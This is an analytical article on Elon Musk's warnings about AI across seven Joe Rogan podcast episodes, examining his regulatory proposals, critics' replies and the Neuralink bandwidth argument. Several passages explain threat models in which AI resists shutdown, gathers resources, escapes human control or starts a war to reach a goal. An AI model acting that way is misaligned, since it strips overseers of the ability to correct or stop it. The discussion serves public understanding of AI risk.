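# Elon Musk's AI warnings on The Joe Rogan Experience, 2018 to 2025

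## Musk's AI record before 2018 and his seven Rogan appearances

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, discussed the dangers of artificial intelligence in seven episodes of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a long-form interview podcast, between September 2018 and October 2025. At the time of the first episode, he was a critic of the AI industry and had recently left the board of OpenAI, a laboratory he helped found. By the fourth, he had started his own AI company, xAI, which competes with OpenAI and makes the chatbot Grok.

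### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, while narrow AI does one job, such as playing chess or keeping a car in its lane. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, though Musk sometimes uses it to mean AI more capable than all humans combined. He often doesn't specify which threshold he means, so a forecast of his can look right or wrong depending on which one a listener assumes. For example, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026) reports that he told *The Economist* in July 2026 that AI would exceed human intelligence in five years, which could refer to either threshold.

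An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains why failed alignment might be an existential risk, and Musk recommended the book soon after it came out. Bostrom treats intelligence as skill at reaching goals, and holds that a very skilled system could have almost any goal, including a trivial or badly specified one. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. A capable enough system would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, even though nobody had given it either aim. If it could also outmanoeuvre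 its makers, they would have no second chance to correct its goal.

### What Musk had said and done by September 2018

Musk began warning publicly about AI in 2014. In June he told CNBC that he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, mainly to keep an eye on the field. In August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October, he called AI probably the biggest existential threat and compared building it to summoning a demon. He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level.

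In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The money was for research on keeping AI beneficial, which few donors funded at the time. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, using Musk's gift and a grant from the Open Philanthropy Project.

In December 2015, Musk co-founded OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory, with the investor Sam Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others. Musk and Altman became its co-chairs, and the backers pledged $1 billion. The founders said they wanted to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, without pressure to earn a financial return, and would share their research widely. In interviews around the launch, Musk and Altman argued that the best protection against misuse of AI was to put it in the hands of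 as many people as possible, so that no single company controlled it. This approach addresses concentrated power, but it does much less about AI that nobody controls, and arguably makes that danger worse by adding to the number of people building powerful systems.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI's announcement cited a potential conflict of interest because Tesla was becoming more focused on AI. There was a basis for this concern. Tesla had sold cars with Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, since 2015, and from October 2016 it said that every new car had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In June 2017 it hired Andrej Karpathy, a research scientist at OpenAI, to lead its work on computer vision. The court record from Musk's later lawsuit adds a good deal to OpenAI's account of his departure.

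Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to make a brain–computer interface, a device that carries signals between the brain and a computer. Its near-term uses were medical, but he also presented it as a way for people to keep up with AI.

Musk made his most direct appeal to politicians on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. He told the governors that AI was a risk to civilisation as a whole, which car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs had never been. Governments normally regulate an industry after something has gone wrong and the public has protested, often for years. Musk argued that this works when each accident harms a limited number of people, but fails when the first serious accident may end civilisation. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, objected that it was odd to propose rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied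 that a regulator's first task would be to learn what was going on, and that rules would come afterwards.

Later that month Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

A similar quarrel in early 2018 is more instructive because it involved an argument. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and linguist, said on a *Wired* podcast that if Musk were serious about the threat, he would stop building self-driving cars, which Pinker described as the first kind of advanced AI people were going to see. He added that Musk evidently did not fear that his cars would decide to mow people down. Musk replied on Twitter on 27 February 2018 that Pinker had missed the difference between narrow AI, such as a car's, and general AI. He wrote that general AI "literally" had a million times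 more computing power and an open-ended utility function. A utility function is the rule a system uses to score outcomes, and an open-ended one sets no limit on what the system might do to raise its score.

Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments*, took Musk's side. Even a perfect self-driving car, he wrote, would have nothing like a mind that could decide to harm or marginalise people, so the good behaviour of a Tesla tells us little about what a general system would do. That seems right as far as it goes. Musk's figure of a million is harder to defend, since no general AI existed in 2018 whose computing power anyone could have measured. Pinker also had a better argument than the one about cars. In *Enlightenment Now*, published that same month, he wrote that the doomsday scenarios require a machine clever enough to take over the world and yet too stupid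 to understand what its makers wanted from it. Musk's tweet leaves that point alone. (Bostrom's usual answer is that such a machine might understand perfectly well what people wanted and have no reason to care.)

Morris conceded one point to Pinker, that work on Autopilot might contribute something to general AI. That point became more important after Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build general systems. In 2018 he could say that the AI he sold was not the kind he warned about. After founding xAI he no longer could, and Pinker's question about why someone so worried would build the technology himself applied much more strongly.

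Musk was still giving these warnings shortly before he met Rogan. At the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2018, he repeated his comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, dropping the earlier "potentially", and again called for public oversight.

### The podcast

Joe Rogan is an American comedian and mixed martial arts commentator. He started the podcast in December 2009 with fellow comedian Brian Redban and now hosts it alone. Most episodes are unscripted conversations with one guest and can last from one hour to more than five. Musk's first appearance lasted two and a half hours and aired live, according to Fortune's *Weed, Flamethrowers, and AI* (2018). His third lasted nearly three and a half hours, according to Tesla North (2021).

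With this much time, Musk can explain a view, return to it and qualify it, so the episodes are a fuller source for his thinking than his tweets or conference appearances. But the format is poor at testing what he says, and a forecast that goes unquestioned has not been scrutinised. Rogan has no training in AI, no second guest is there to disagree, and Rogan often lets factual claims pass. When Donald Trump came on the show during the 2024 presidential campaign, CNN counted 32 false claims and found that Rogan had challenged none of them.

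In early November 2026 the YouTube channel of *The Joe Rogan Experience* had 21 million subscribers and 6.6 billion total views. By the end of that month Rogan had released 2,588 episodes (Hartley, 2026, *Joe Rogan Ousted From Top Spot on Podcast Chart*). Edison Research's *The Top Podcasts in the U.S. Q2 2026* (2026) ranked the show first in the United States by reach among weekly podcast listeners aged 13 and over. It was also Spotify's most popular podcast worldwide for the seventh consecutive year (Stern, 2026, *Spotify Wrapped 2026 Results Revealed*). On Apple's American chart it fell from first place in 2025 to third in 2026. Cartwright (2026), in *Joe Rogan Makes U-Turn as He Vows to Step Back From Politics*, describes Rogan's influence on political discussion as strongest among younger men.

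JRE Library, an independent site that keeps statistics on the show, lists Musk's 2018 episode as the most watched, with 69 million views on YouTube. In another count, the most watched is a 2019 episode with Bob Lazar, who says he once worked on alien spacecraft. No one knows how many viewers of Musk's episode took in his warnings about AI. He smoked marijuana on camera during the episode, the press wrote mostly about that, and Tesla's shares fell by about 9 per cent.

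### The seven episodes

| Episode | Date | Musk's position in AI at the time | Main AI theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1169 | 6 September 2018 | Head of Tesla and Neuralink; off OpenAI's board since February | AI beyond human control, and warnings no one heeded |
| 1470 | 7 May 2020 | Head of Tesla and Neuralink; no role at OpenAI, which had added a profit-seeking arm in 2019 | Joining brains to computers |
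| 1609 | 11 February 2021 | As in 2020, with Tesla now testing its "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads | The case for a federal AI regulator |
| 2054 | 31 October 2023 | Owner of xAI, founded that year and days away from unveiling Grok | AI built by people he called "extinctionists" |
| 2223 | 4 November 2024 | Owner of xAI; suing OpenAI | The odds of a bad outcome, and dates for superhuman AI |
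| 2281 | 28 February 2025 | Owner of xAI, which had released Grok 3 that month; leader of a bid for OpenAI that its board had rejected | The odds of annihilation, and "woke" AI |
| 2404 | 31 October 2025 | Owner of xAI, by then merged with his social network X | Truth-seeking AI as the remedy |

Fortune reported early on 7 September 2018 that Musk had spoken on his first episode late on Thursday, 6 September. Some lists, including the web page *Elon Musk Makes Multiple Appearances on Joe Rogan Experience Podcast*, date the episode to 7 September.

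Musk did not appear on the show for more than two and a half years after February 2021. In that time OpenAI released ChatGPT, public interest in AI soared and Musk founded xAI. Four of his seven appearances then fell within two years. Comparisons between the early and late Musk therefore rest on three episodes from before the chatbot boom and four from after it, and none comes from the period when he changed course. The November 2024 episode came out on the eve of the American presidential election, when Musk was campaigning for Trump, and Rogan endorsed Trump as he released it. By February 2025 Musk was working for the Trump administration on cuts to federal spending, so both conversations covered a great deal of politics as well as AI.

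Musk does not appear to have made an eighth visit in 2026. Smart (2025), in *Elon Musk Claims 'Straight, White Men' Could Be Executed By AI*, counted the October 2025 episode as the seventh. That episode, number 2404, was the fourth most popular of 2026 on Apple's American chart, and Stern's *Joe Rogan Dethroned as Apple Podcasts Reveals Most Popular Podcasts of 2026* (2026) lists no later one with Musk in the top ten. A Musk episode had also come fourth in 2025, according to TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Is the No. 1 Podcast of 2025 on Apple Charts*, so a new one would probably have made the list unless Rogan released it too late to count. Musk did give long interviews elsewhere, to *The Economist* in July and to his biographer Walter Isaacson, for a podcast, in October. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) reports that he told Isaacson AI and robots would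 have to fix the American budget deficit.

All the transcripts of the seven episodes are unofficial, and they differ in wording and sometimes in whether they attribute a line to Musk or Rogan. A quotation is reasonably reliable if a second transcript or the recording confirms it, but not if it appears only on sites that summarise the show.

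## September 2018: AI beyond human control and warnings no one heeded

Rogan brought up AI early in episode 1169, after he and Musk had talked about flamethrowers and tunnels under Los Angeles. He said Musk and the writer and podcaster Sam Harris had frightened him about it, and he compared AI to a genie that nobody could put back in its bottle. He asked whether AI was one of Musk's main worries about the future. Musk said it was, but "less of a worry than it used to be", mostly because he had become more fatalistic. Rogan asked if he worried less because he had given up some hope, and Musk more or less agreed.

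Nothing in that answer suggests that Musk thought the danger had shrunk. He had stopped expecting anyone to do much about it.

### What Musk expected from AI

Musk told Rogan that AI was "definitely going to be outside of human control", but "not necessarily bad". Later he said that the outcome could be terrible or great, and that the only certainty was that people would not control it. He also accepted the word "singularity", which futurists use for the point when AI improves itself faster than anyone can follow, and compared it to a black hole, where no observer can see past the event horizon.

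Musk was certain that AI would be beyond human control, though he was unsure about everything else, and he gave Rogan no argument for it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offers one, but it treats loss of control as something that enough work on alignment might prevent. Musk had funded such work in 2015, but by 2018 he no longer talked as if it could succeed.

Musk didn't say when any of this would happen, so the AI part of the episode contains no dated forecast to check. Rogan asked how far away a machine was that could make up its own mind. Musk replied that a company is already a "cybernetic collective" of people and machines, and that everyone who uses Google is helping to program a kind of collective AI. When Rogan asked whether "too late" was years or decades off, Musk only objected to the phrase "doomsday countdown".

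Musk was more definite about the period before AI escapes control. He said that people would find it very tempting to use AI as a weapon and certainly would do so, and that on the way to "serious AI" the main danger was probably "more humans using it against each other". This risk is separate from loss of control, because a weapon is dangerous when it does what its owner wants. Alignment in the narrow sense therefore does nothing to prevent its use. Fourteen months earlier, Musk had given the governors in Rhode Island an example of loss of control. He imagined an AI that tries to maximise the value of a share portfolio by buying defence stocks, betting against consumer stocks and sending an airliner over a battle zone to start a war that nobody wants.

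The best-known phrase from the conversation is Musk's remark that "we are the biological bootloader for AI". A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then has nothing left to do. Musk meant that people are building ever more intelligent machines and will end up with a very small share of all intelligence. He had used the image on Twitter in August 2014, when he hoped that humans were not just a bootloader but feared that they probably were, and he did not repeat that hope to Rogan.

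He added that AI would resemble the people who made it, because their likes, hatreds and fears are all over the internet. The two main transcripts differ on his wording here. In Sonix's *Joe Rogan Experience #1169*, AI is strangely "informed" by the human limbic system (roughly, the emotional part of the brain), while in The Singju Post's version it "isn't formed" by that system. Only the first makes sense, since Musk went on to call AI "our id writ large".

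Rogan wondered why a superior machine would keep such a violent and wasteful species alive, and suggested that it might see humans as humans see warring chimpanzees. Musk asked how much people think about chimpanzees, and answered that they don't think about them much. On this view, AI might never judge humanity at all, but its indifference could still be dangerous. Chimpanzees are endangered partly because people clear forests for reasons that have nothing to do with them.

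Musk said the best outcome he could see was for people to merge with AI, which he intended Neuralink to make possible. He added that he would rather be optimistic and wrong than pessimistic and right. That is a sensible rule for keeping one's spirits up but a poor one for deciding how much to spend on precautions, and Musk's own case for early regulation depends on rejecting it.

### The failed warnings and the insight committee

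When Rogan asked what had made him fatalistic, Musk said he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, and that the effort had been futile. This exchange includes the line the episode is remembered for, "nobody listened", but the transcripts differ on who says it first. The Sonix transcript doesn't name the speakers, but its order of turns indicates that Musk says it first and Rogan repeats it as a question. In The Singju Post's version, Musk stops at "I tried for years", Rogan adds "Nobody listened", and Musk repeats it. Musk says the words in both versions, so the claim is his, though he may have picked up the phrasing from Rogan.

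Later Musk said he had met President Obama solely to talk about AI, had met with Congress, and had spoken at a meeting of "all 50 governors". The number of governors is an exaggeration. In The Singju Post's transcript of the 2017 event, the host, Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada, counts "30 plus governors" in the room. "No one seemed to realize where this was going," Musk told Rogan. He thought the people he had warned had not quite understood, had not believed the danger was near, or had not known what to do.

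Musk wanted a government committee to gain insight into AI and propose rules once its members understood the field. He had made a similar but stronger request to the governors in 2017, when he described a regulatory agency and said regulators should make every company pause until they were convinced it was safe to go on. He argued that a company that held back alone would lose to its rivals, and its shareholders would ask why it was falling behind. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) quotes milder remarks from a Tesla earnings call three weeks later, in which he separated insight from oversight and denied that he wanted to stop AI development. The statements are compatible, since a pause for safety checks is not a permanent stop. But Musk told Rogan that he had asked for both a committee and a slowdown, and a slowdown is a far bigger request.

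Musk argued for acting early because regulation follows harm by years, a point he had also made to the governors. He told Rogan that some sort of insight committee normally forms only after deaths, an outcry and an investigation, and that rules and oversight come later still. His example was the car industry's long fight against compulsory seat belts. He thought a ten-year delay after AI becomes dangerous would be too long, so he proposed forming the committee before anyone died, with rules and oversight to follow.

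Most people would accept Musk's premise that regulation is slow, but his premise that AI will leave no time to recover from the first serious harm is harder to accept. It fits poorly with his own forecast that AI would be weaponised. If people turned AI on each other before it escaped control, there would be visible victims, and probably an outcry, while humans were still in charge. Events in 2026 fit the premise about slow regulation well. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the Trump administration met with leading AI companies in August to discuss government review of frontier models before launch, after several incidents in which advanced models seemed to go rogue. Harm had again come before rules. The government still had time to respond, although that is little evidence of how much time a much more capable system would leave.

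Rogan disliked the idea of a government committee and said he did not want the government to handle AI. When Musk asked who should, Rogan answered, "I want you to handle this." He cited Mike Pence, then the vice president, as a politician who knew nothing about the subject. Musk seemed embarrassed and said he had no power to regulate other companies.

That reply is stronger than it sounds, because if companies race out of fear of each other, one well-meaning owner can slow only his own company while the others continue. Rogan then suggested that the companies might agree among themselves, as "we have agreements" against dumping toxic waste. But laws backed by inspectors and fines stop most factories from dumping waste, so his example supports the regulation he had just rejected. Musk did not point this out, and the conversation moved on to chimpanzees.

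### Whether nobody listened

Musk made an exception for Obama, who he said "certainly listened". *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Musk later said he used this meeting, his only one-on-one with Obama as president, to push for AI regulation.

By the time of the podcast, the federal government had also created something close to an insight committee. In May 2016, the Obama administration chartered a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, with members from the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and more than a dozen other departments and agencies. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists among its tasks advising on policy, monitoring AI in industry and research, and watching for important milestones. The White House also co-hosted five public workshops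 and received 161 responses to a request for information. It is unclear whether Musk's meeting played any part in this. The subcommittee had no authority over companies, so it was much weaker than the agency he described to the governors, but it did roughly what he told Rogan a first committee should do.

The administration looked into the matter and disagreed with him. The National Science and Technology Council thought it very unlikely that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", a line quoted in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016). The White House (2016) published a follow-up on automation and jobs that December.

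Obama took the same line in an interview with *Wired*. Like Musk, he distinguished general from specialised AI, but he said his science advisers had given him the impression that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away". According to Splinter's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life*, he recommended keeping somebody close to the power cord in case general AI did arrive, and said most people were more worried about losing their jobs to a machine. The power cord is a weak safeguard against a system that resists being switched off, as the one Bostrom describes would. The advisers' 20-year forecast also looks less plausible now, because few researchers would still call human-level AI by 2036 very unlikely.

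Congress did a little more than Musk's account suggests. In December 2017 members of both parties introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which would have created a federal advisory committee on AI, but it never passed. In August 2018, less than a month before the episode, Donald Trump signed a defence bill that set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent government body to study the technology and recommend policy. The commission focused much more on American security and competition with other countries than on loss of control.

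The governors' reactions varied. John Hickenlooper of Colorado told NPR a few days after the 2017 meeting that he had spent more time thinking about Musk's warning than about anything else he heard there. KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) carried the interview, in which he repeated the timing argument approvingly and suggested that governors from both parties might work on solutions together. He also gave his own reason for acting early, which was that regulating an existing industry means taking something away from people who already have it.

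Doug Ducey of Arizona, who objected to making rules so soon, also asked Musk what kind of regulation he had in mind apart from slowing down. Musk never properly answered. He repeated that insight should come first, and predicted that officials would be very afraid once they understood. He did not say what a regulator should measure or what would count as safe. A governor who left that meeting convinced of the danger would have had little to put in a bill, and might also have wondered what a single state could do.

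CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reported that while in Rhode Island, Musk also met privately with the governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut and discussed letting carmakers sell directly to customers, as Tesla does.

His warning made no lasting impression on most of the audience. In early 2025 NBC News contacted nearly 20 governors who had attended, and only one, Terry McAuliffe of Virginia, recalled the appearance in any detail. He said Musk had "scared a lot of the governors in the room". Dennis Daugaard of South Dakota remembered only that Musk was worried about AI. These details come from an adapted copy of NBC News' *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different*, so the exact wording may not be reliable.

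Musk had some serious support among AI researchers. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, had been warning since 2014 about capable systems with badly specified goals. A 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues found that the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. Musk was much more certain that humans would lose control of AI, but 5 per cent is still a high risk for an outcome that severe.

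Many others thought him wrong, mostly about timing. Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, collected five replies:

| Respondent | View of the existential threat | What they wanted instead |
|---|---|---|
| Oren Etzioni, Allen Institute for AI | A distraction from jobs and weapons | Better public information and AI "guardians" to monitor other AI; no new regulator |
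| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | Alarmist; most of the 300 researchers he surveyed expected human-level machines to take at least 50 years | Regulation now, but of existing AI: biased algorithms, killer robots, loss of privacy |
| Martin Ford, author of *Rise of the Robots* | Legitimate, but probably 30 to 50 years off or more | Attention to unemployment, cybercrime and military robots; no limits that would help China |
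| Fei-Fei Li, Stanford | Did not address it directly | A wider range of people developing AI, since machine values are human values |
| Raja Chatila, chair of an ethics initiative at the engineers' body IEEE | Less pressing than the pursuit of growth at society's expense | Transparency, accountability and ethical design |

The objection about timing was reasonable in 2017, but it does not refute Musk's argument. He wanted insight early because rules take years to make, and a threat 30 years away can still justify a committee today. The objection is a stronger argument against slowing AI down, which has immediate downsides. Walsh also expected safety researchers to have worked out the necessary safeguards by the time they were needed, an expectation that fails if the machines arrive much sooner than he thought.

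Ford's point about China is harder to dismiss. He worried that Chinese companies would overtake American ones that stayed at home and obeyed the rules. Musk had told the governors that regulation would not drive companies abroad, since Boeing still built its aircraft in the United States, but that example is not relevant to Ford's concern.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, disagreed for a different reason. He told NPR that the desire to dominate is correlated with testosterone, "which AI systems won't have", and not with intelligence. His objection applies to films in which robots hate people, but not to Bostrom's argument, which doesn't assume that an AI would want to dominate.

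Musk's critics also warned about AI weapons. Etzioni, Walsh and Ford all named military AI as one of the real dangers, and the National Science and Technology Council acknowledged that moving away from direct human control of weapons carried risks. A month after calling Musk's remarks alarmist, Walsh released an open letter in which 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk, asked the United Nations to protect people from autonomous weapons.

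"Nobody listened" is therefore true only in a narrow sense. No government slowed AI development or gave a regulator power over it, the two things Musk had asked for. But a president heard him out, federal officials studied the question, at least one governor wanted to act, and experts answered him in public. Most of them understood the warning but thought the danger was distant. Musk acknowledged to Rogan that some people "didn't think it was near term", but "nobody listened" makes a disagreement about timing sound like a failure to listen.

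Politicians paid more attention once chatbots had made AI familiar. On 13 September 2023 Musk joined Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Microsoft at a Capitol meeting called the "AI Insight Forum" (Social Media Today). He also met White House aides about AI that day, according to Fortune (2024). Governors returned to the subject too. Doug Burgum of North Dakota, who in 2017 had asked Musk about the cybersecurity of cars, later moderated a session on AI risks. The National Governors Association's account, *Governors Discuss Artificial Intelligence Risks and Regulatory Priorities*, noted that states were taking the lead in the absence of overarching federal rules. In February 2026 Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, defended the states' right to make such rules. He emphasised harm to children, according to Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026), which is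 a much narrower concern than the end of civilisation.

### How the press covered the episode

Fortune ran a Bloomberg report within hours of the broadcast. Its headline mentioned weed first, flamethrowers second and AI third, and its opening sentence was about whiskey and marijuana. In South Africa, where "dagga" means cannabis, TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* said Musk's comments had "got lost in the smoke" and then went through five of his statements about AI.

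Fox Business' *Elon Musk takes a fatalistic view toward AI* covered the AI remarks at length, including the weapons warning and the timing argument, and did not mention that Musk had smoked marijuana. Readers in September 2018 could therefore find out what he had said about AI, though they probably heard about the marijuana first.

Some news coverage changed the details of what Musk said. TimesLIVE reported that he was "no longer fearful" about AI, but he had said only that he worried less. Fox Business reported that he warned against waiting ten years "to the point where something is dangerous". In both transcripts, the ten years start at that point. The difference matters because his argument was about how long governments take to respond after a danger appears.

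Rogan later shared the passage about Obama, Congress and the governors again. According to Sportskeeda, he predicted that it would feature in a documentary in 2050, after AI had taken over the world.

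## 2018 and 2020: joining brains to computers as the answer to AI

By September 2018, Musk had given up on slowing AI down, but he still offered a remedy. When Rogan asked whether people would merge with the technology or be replaced by it, Musk answered, "If you can't beat it, join it." He returned to the idea in episode 1470, on 7 May 2020, when he described the implant Neuralink was developing and gave figures for the problem. Rev's *Joe Rogan Elon Musk Podcast Transcript May 7, 2020* (2020) labels the speakers and includes timestamps, but it has some obvious mishearings, such as "lymphic" for "limbic".

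### The argument for merging

Musk starts from a picture of the brain in two layers, the emotional limbic system and the cortex, which does the thinking. In 2018 he told Rogan that people imagine the cortex is in charge, when it actually spends most of its effort keeping the limbic system happy. The cortex is much the cleverer of the two, yet they get along, and Musk had never met anyone who wanted to delete either one. AI could become a third layer, cleverer than the cortex and just as closely tied to it. (In 2020 he admitted that "brain purists" would argue with this picture. They would, because emotion and reasoning share a good deal of circuitry, but the argument needs only a simple part and a clever part that cooperate.)

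Musk thought the third layer already existed in a weak form. A phone stores videos perfectly and answers almost any factual question, and people who leave it at home feel as if they have lost a limb, so in his view everyone is already a cyborg. But the connection between person and phone is slow, and he compared it to a "tiny straw" that has to become a "giant river". He thought output was the slowest part and had become slower, since people who once typed with ten fingers now use two thumbs.

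Musk's last step was to present the brain link as a safety measure. He said that with enough bandwidth between the cortex and its AI extension, the AI would not in practice separate from the person. Anyone who wanted the link could have it, he argued, because they would earn so much more afterwards that the price would not matter. If billions of people joined, he said, the future would follow "the sum of human will". A few minutes earlier he had said that AI would definitely be outside human control. He may have meant that merging was the one exception, but he never said so.

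In 2020 he added a reason that applies even if AI turns out benign. He said people would still be "left behind" because they are too dumb to keep up. Rogan was more worried about inequality, and suggested that the first buyers would get too far ahead for anyone else to catch them. Musk thought this was a smaller problem because abilities already differ enormously, and the 8,000 people at SpaceX can together build rockets that none of them could build alone. He was more concerned about AI "vastly beyond us and decoupled from human will".

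In 2020, Rogan concluded that merging was more or less a requirement for survival. "It's not a requirement," Musk answered, saying people needed it only if they wanted to come along for the ride. This was a weaker claim than he had made in 2018, when he described the same link as Neuralink's purpose "from a long term existential standpoint".

### The data rate

Musk told Rogan in 2020 that a person typing with their thumbs sends perhaps 100 bits per second, by a generous estimate, while gigabits are trivial for a computer. He concluded that a computer could do things "a million times faster", and that talking to a human would eventually bore it as much as talking to a tree would bore a person.

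His own figures give a bigger gap, since a gigabit is a billion bits and a billion divided by 100 is ten million. He also mentioned a hundred terabytes. If he meant per second, the ratio would be about eight trillion.

The human figure is too high as well. In information theory, a signal carries information only to the extent that the receiver couldn't predict it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) applies this to typing. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is 10 characters, or about 10 bits, per second. By the same method, someone typing 40 words a minute with their thumbs sends about 3 bits per second. Musk's figure of 100 is closer to the 80 bits a computer needs to store each second of the fast typist's text, at eight bits a character.

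Correcting the figure widens the gap to about 300 million, which seems to help Musk, but his remedy works only if people's fingers are what slows them down. Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, collected evidence against this. One example is solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The player studies the cube, puts on the blindfold and solves it from memory, so the looking and the turning happen separately. In a recent world record of 12.78 seconds, the player spent about 5.5 seconds looking. A cube has about 2 to the power of 65 possible arrangements, so the player took in about 65 bits in that time, or roughly 12 per second. If the hands were the bottleneck, the looking would have taken a small fraction of the total time instead of nearly half.

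Zheng and Meister found similar rates across very different activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing *StarCraft* professionally | 10 |
| Best performance in laboratory movement tasks | 10–12 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
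| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

"Ten bits per second" is therefore a rough estimate, and some entries are several times higher. Part of the spread comes from differences in method. English narrated at a comfortable 160 words a minute is about 13 bits per second, while the figure of 39 for speech comes from a study that made less allowance for how predictable language is. Which figure is used hardly matters for Musk's argument, because even 50 bits per second is 20 million times slower than a gigabit per second.

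Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people have a rich inner life they could express if they had a faster way to do it. At any moment a person could do any of about a thousand things, so it feels as if they could do them all at once, but in practice they do them one after another. Zheng and Meister quote Musk's remark that fingers are too slow, in nearly the same words that The Singju Post gives for the 2018 episode. They predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he might as well use a telephone.

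Musk is right that typing with thumbs is slow, since people can speak several times faster than they can type on a phone. But dictation already gives them most of that extra speed without surgery.

Musk also argued that words lose information. In 2020 he told Rogan that a speaker compresses a complex idea into words, and the listener unpacks them and gets at best a very incomplete version. In his view, a direct link would carry the whole idea. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues instead that short sentences work because people who are talking already share a language, a history and a situation, so the speaker only has to supply a small update. On this view, the brain may not contain a finished, detailed thought for an implant to send. Jiang concedes that all the measured rates come from people using their natural bodies, and that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings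 might exist, though no one has measured one. The evidence against Musk is strong but not conclusive.

Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, puts human perception and behaviour at under 50 bits per second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, even though his company has a commercial interest in fast implants. Paradromics still argues for implants that record far more data than that. The brain's signals are noisy and spread over many neurons, so an implant may have to record a huge amount to recover a slow message reliably. More electrodes can therefore greatly help someone who cannot speak, but they do very little to help anyone think at the speed of a computer.

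### Whether a fast link would give people control

Suppose that the ceiling did not exist and people could exchange gigabits with an AI. It still would not follow that they controlled it.

Musk's comparison with the limbic system is the most interesting part of his case, because it shows that a clever system can serve a simpler one. But bandwidth does not explain why the cortex serves the limbic system. The two evolved together in one body, and both die if it starves. An AI's goals come from its training, and it could outlast its user. If its goals took no account of what the user wanted, a faster connection would not change that. The connection might even make things worse. Musk told Rogan that the implant would write to neurons as well as read them, which would give a hostile AI a way to influence the person meant to direct it.

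A slow connection, however, is enough to direct a system that follows instructions. A passenger can send a taxi across a city with two words. High bandwidth is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control, which depends on whether the AI tries to do what people want. This is the alignment problem, and it would have to be solved before merging with AI could give people control over it.

Human speed does limit detailed supervision. At 10 bits per second, a person can answer at most ten yes-or-no questions a second, so an AI that makes millions of decisions a second must make almost all of them on its own. Jiang's account of speech implants suggests that a better connection would not remove this limit. An implant may detect words that the user is only reading, imagining or deliberately holding back, and these become the user's own statement only once the user selects and approves them.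 Under the same rule, a merged AI would constantly have to wait for the user's approval, but without it the AI would act on guesses about what the user wanted. Zheng and Meister expect roads to be rebuilt one day for machines that process kilobits per second, and they advise humans to stay off them, as snails should stay off highways.

Musk's "sum of human will" has two further problems. First, billions of people want incompatible things, and he had told Rogan in the same conversation that they would use AI as a weapon against each other. Giving everyone an AI extension might keep the sides evenly matched, but it would not make them agree. Second, nothing would stop a company from building an AI with no human attached. If a human partner is as slow as a tree, that company's AI would have the advantage, and the race Musk had described to the governors would continue.

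### What Musk forecast for Neuralink and what happened

In 2018 Musk said that Neuralink would have something to announce "in a few months" that was at least ten times better than anything else. The company presented its design ten months later, in July 2019. The device had up to 3,072 electrodes, while the standard array that researchers were implanting in people had about 100. Musk's claim was fair on that measure, although Neuralink had tested the device only in animals.

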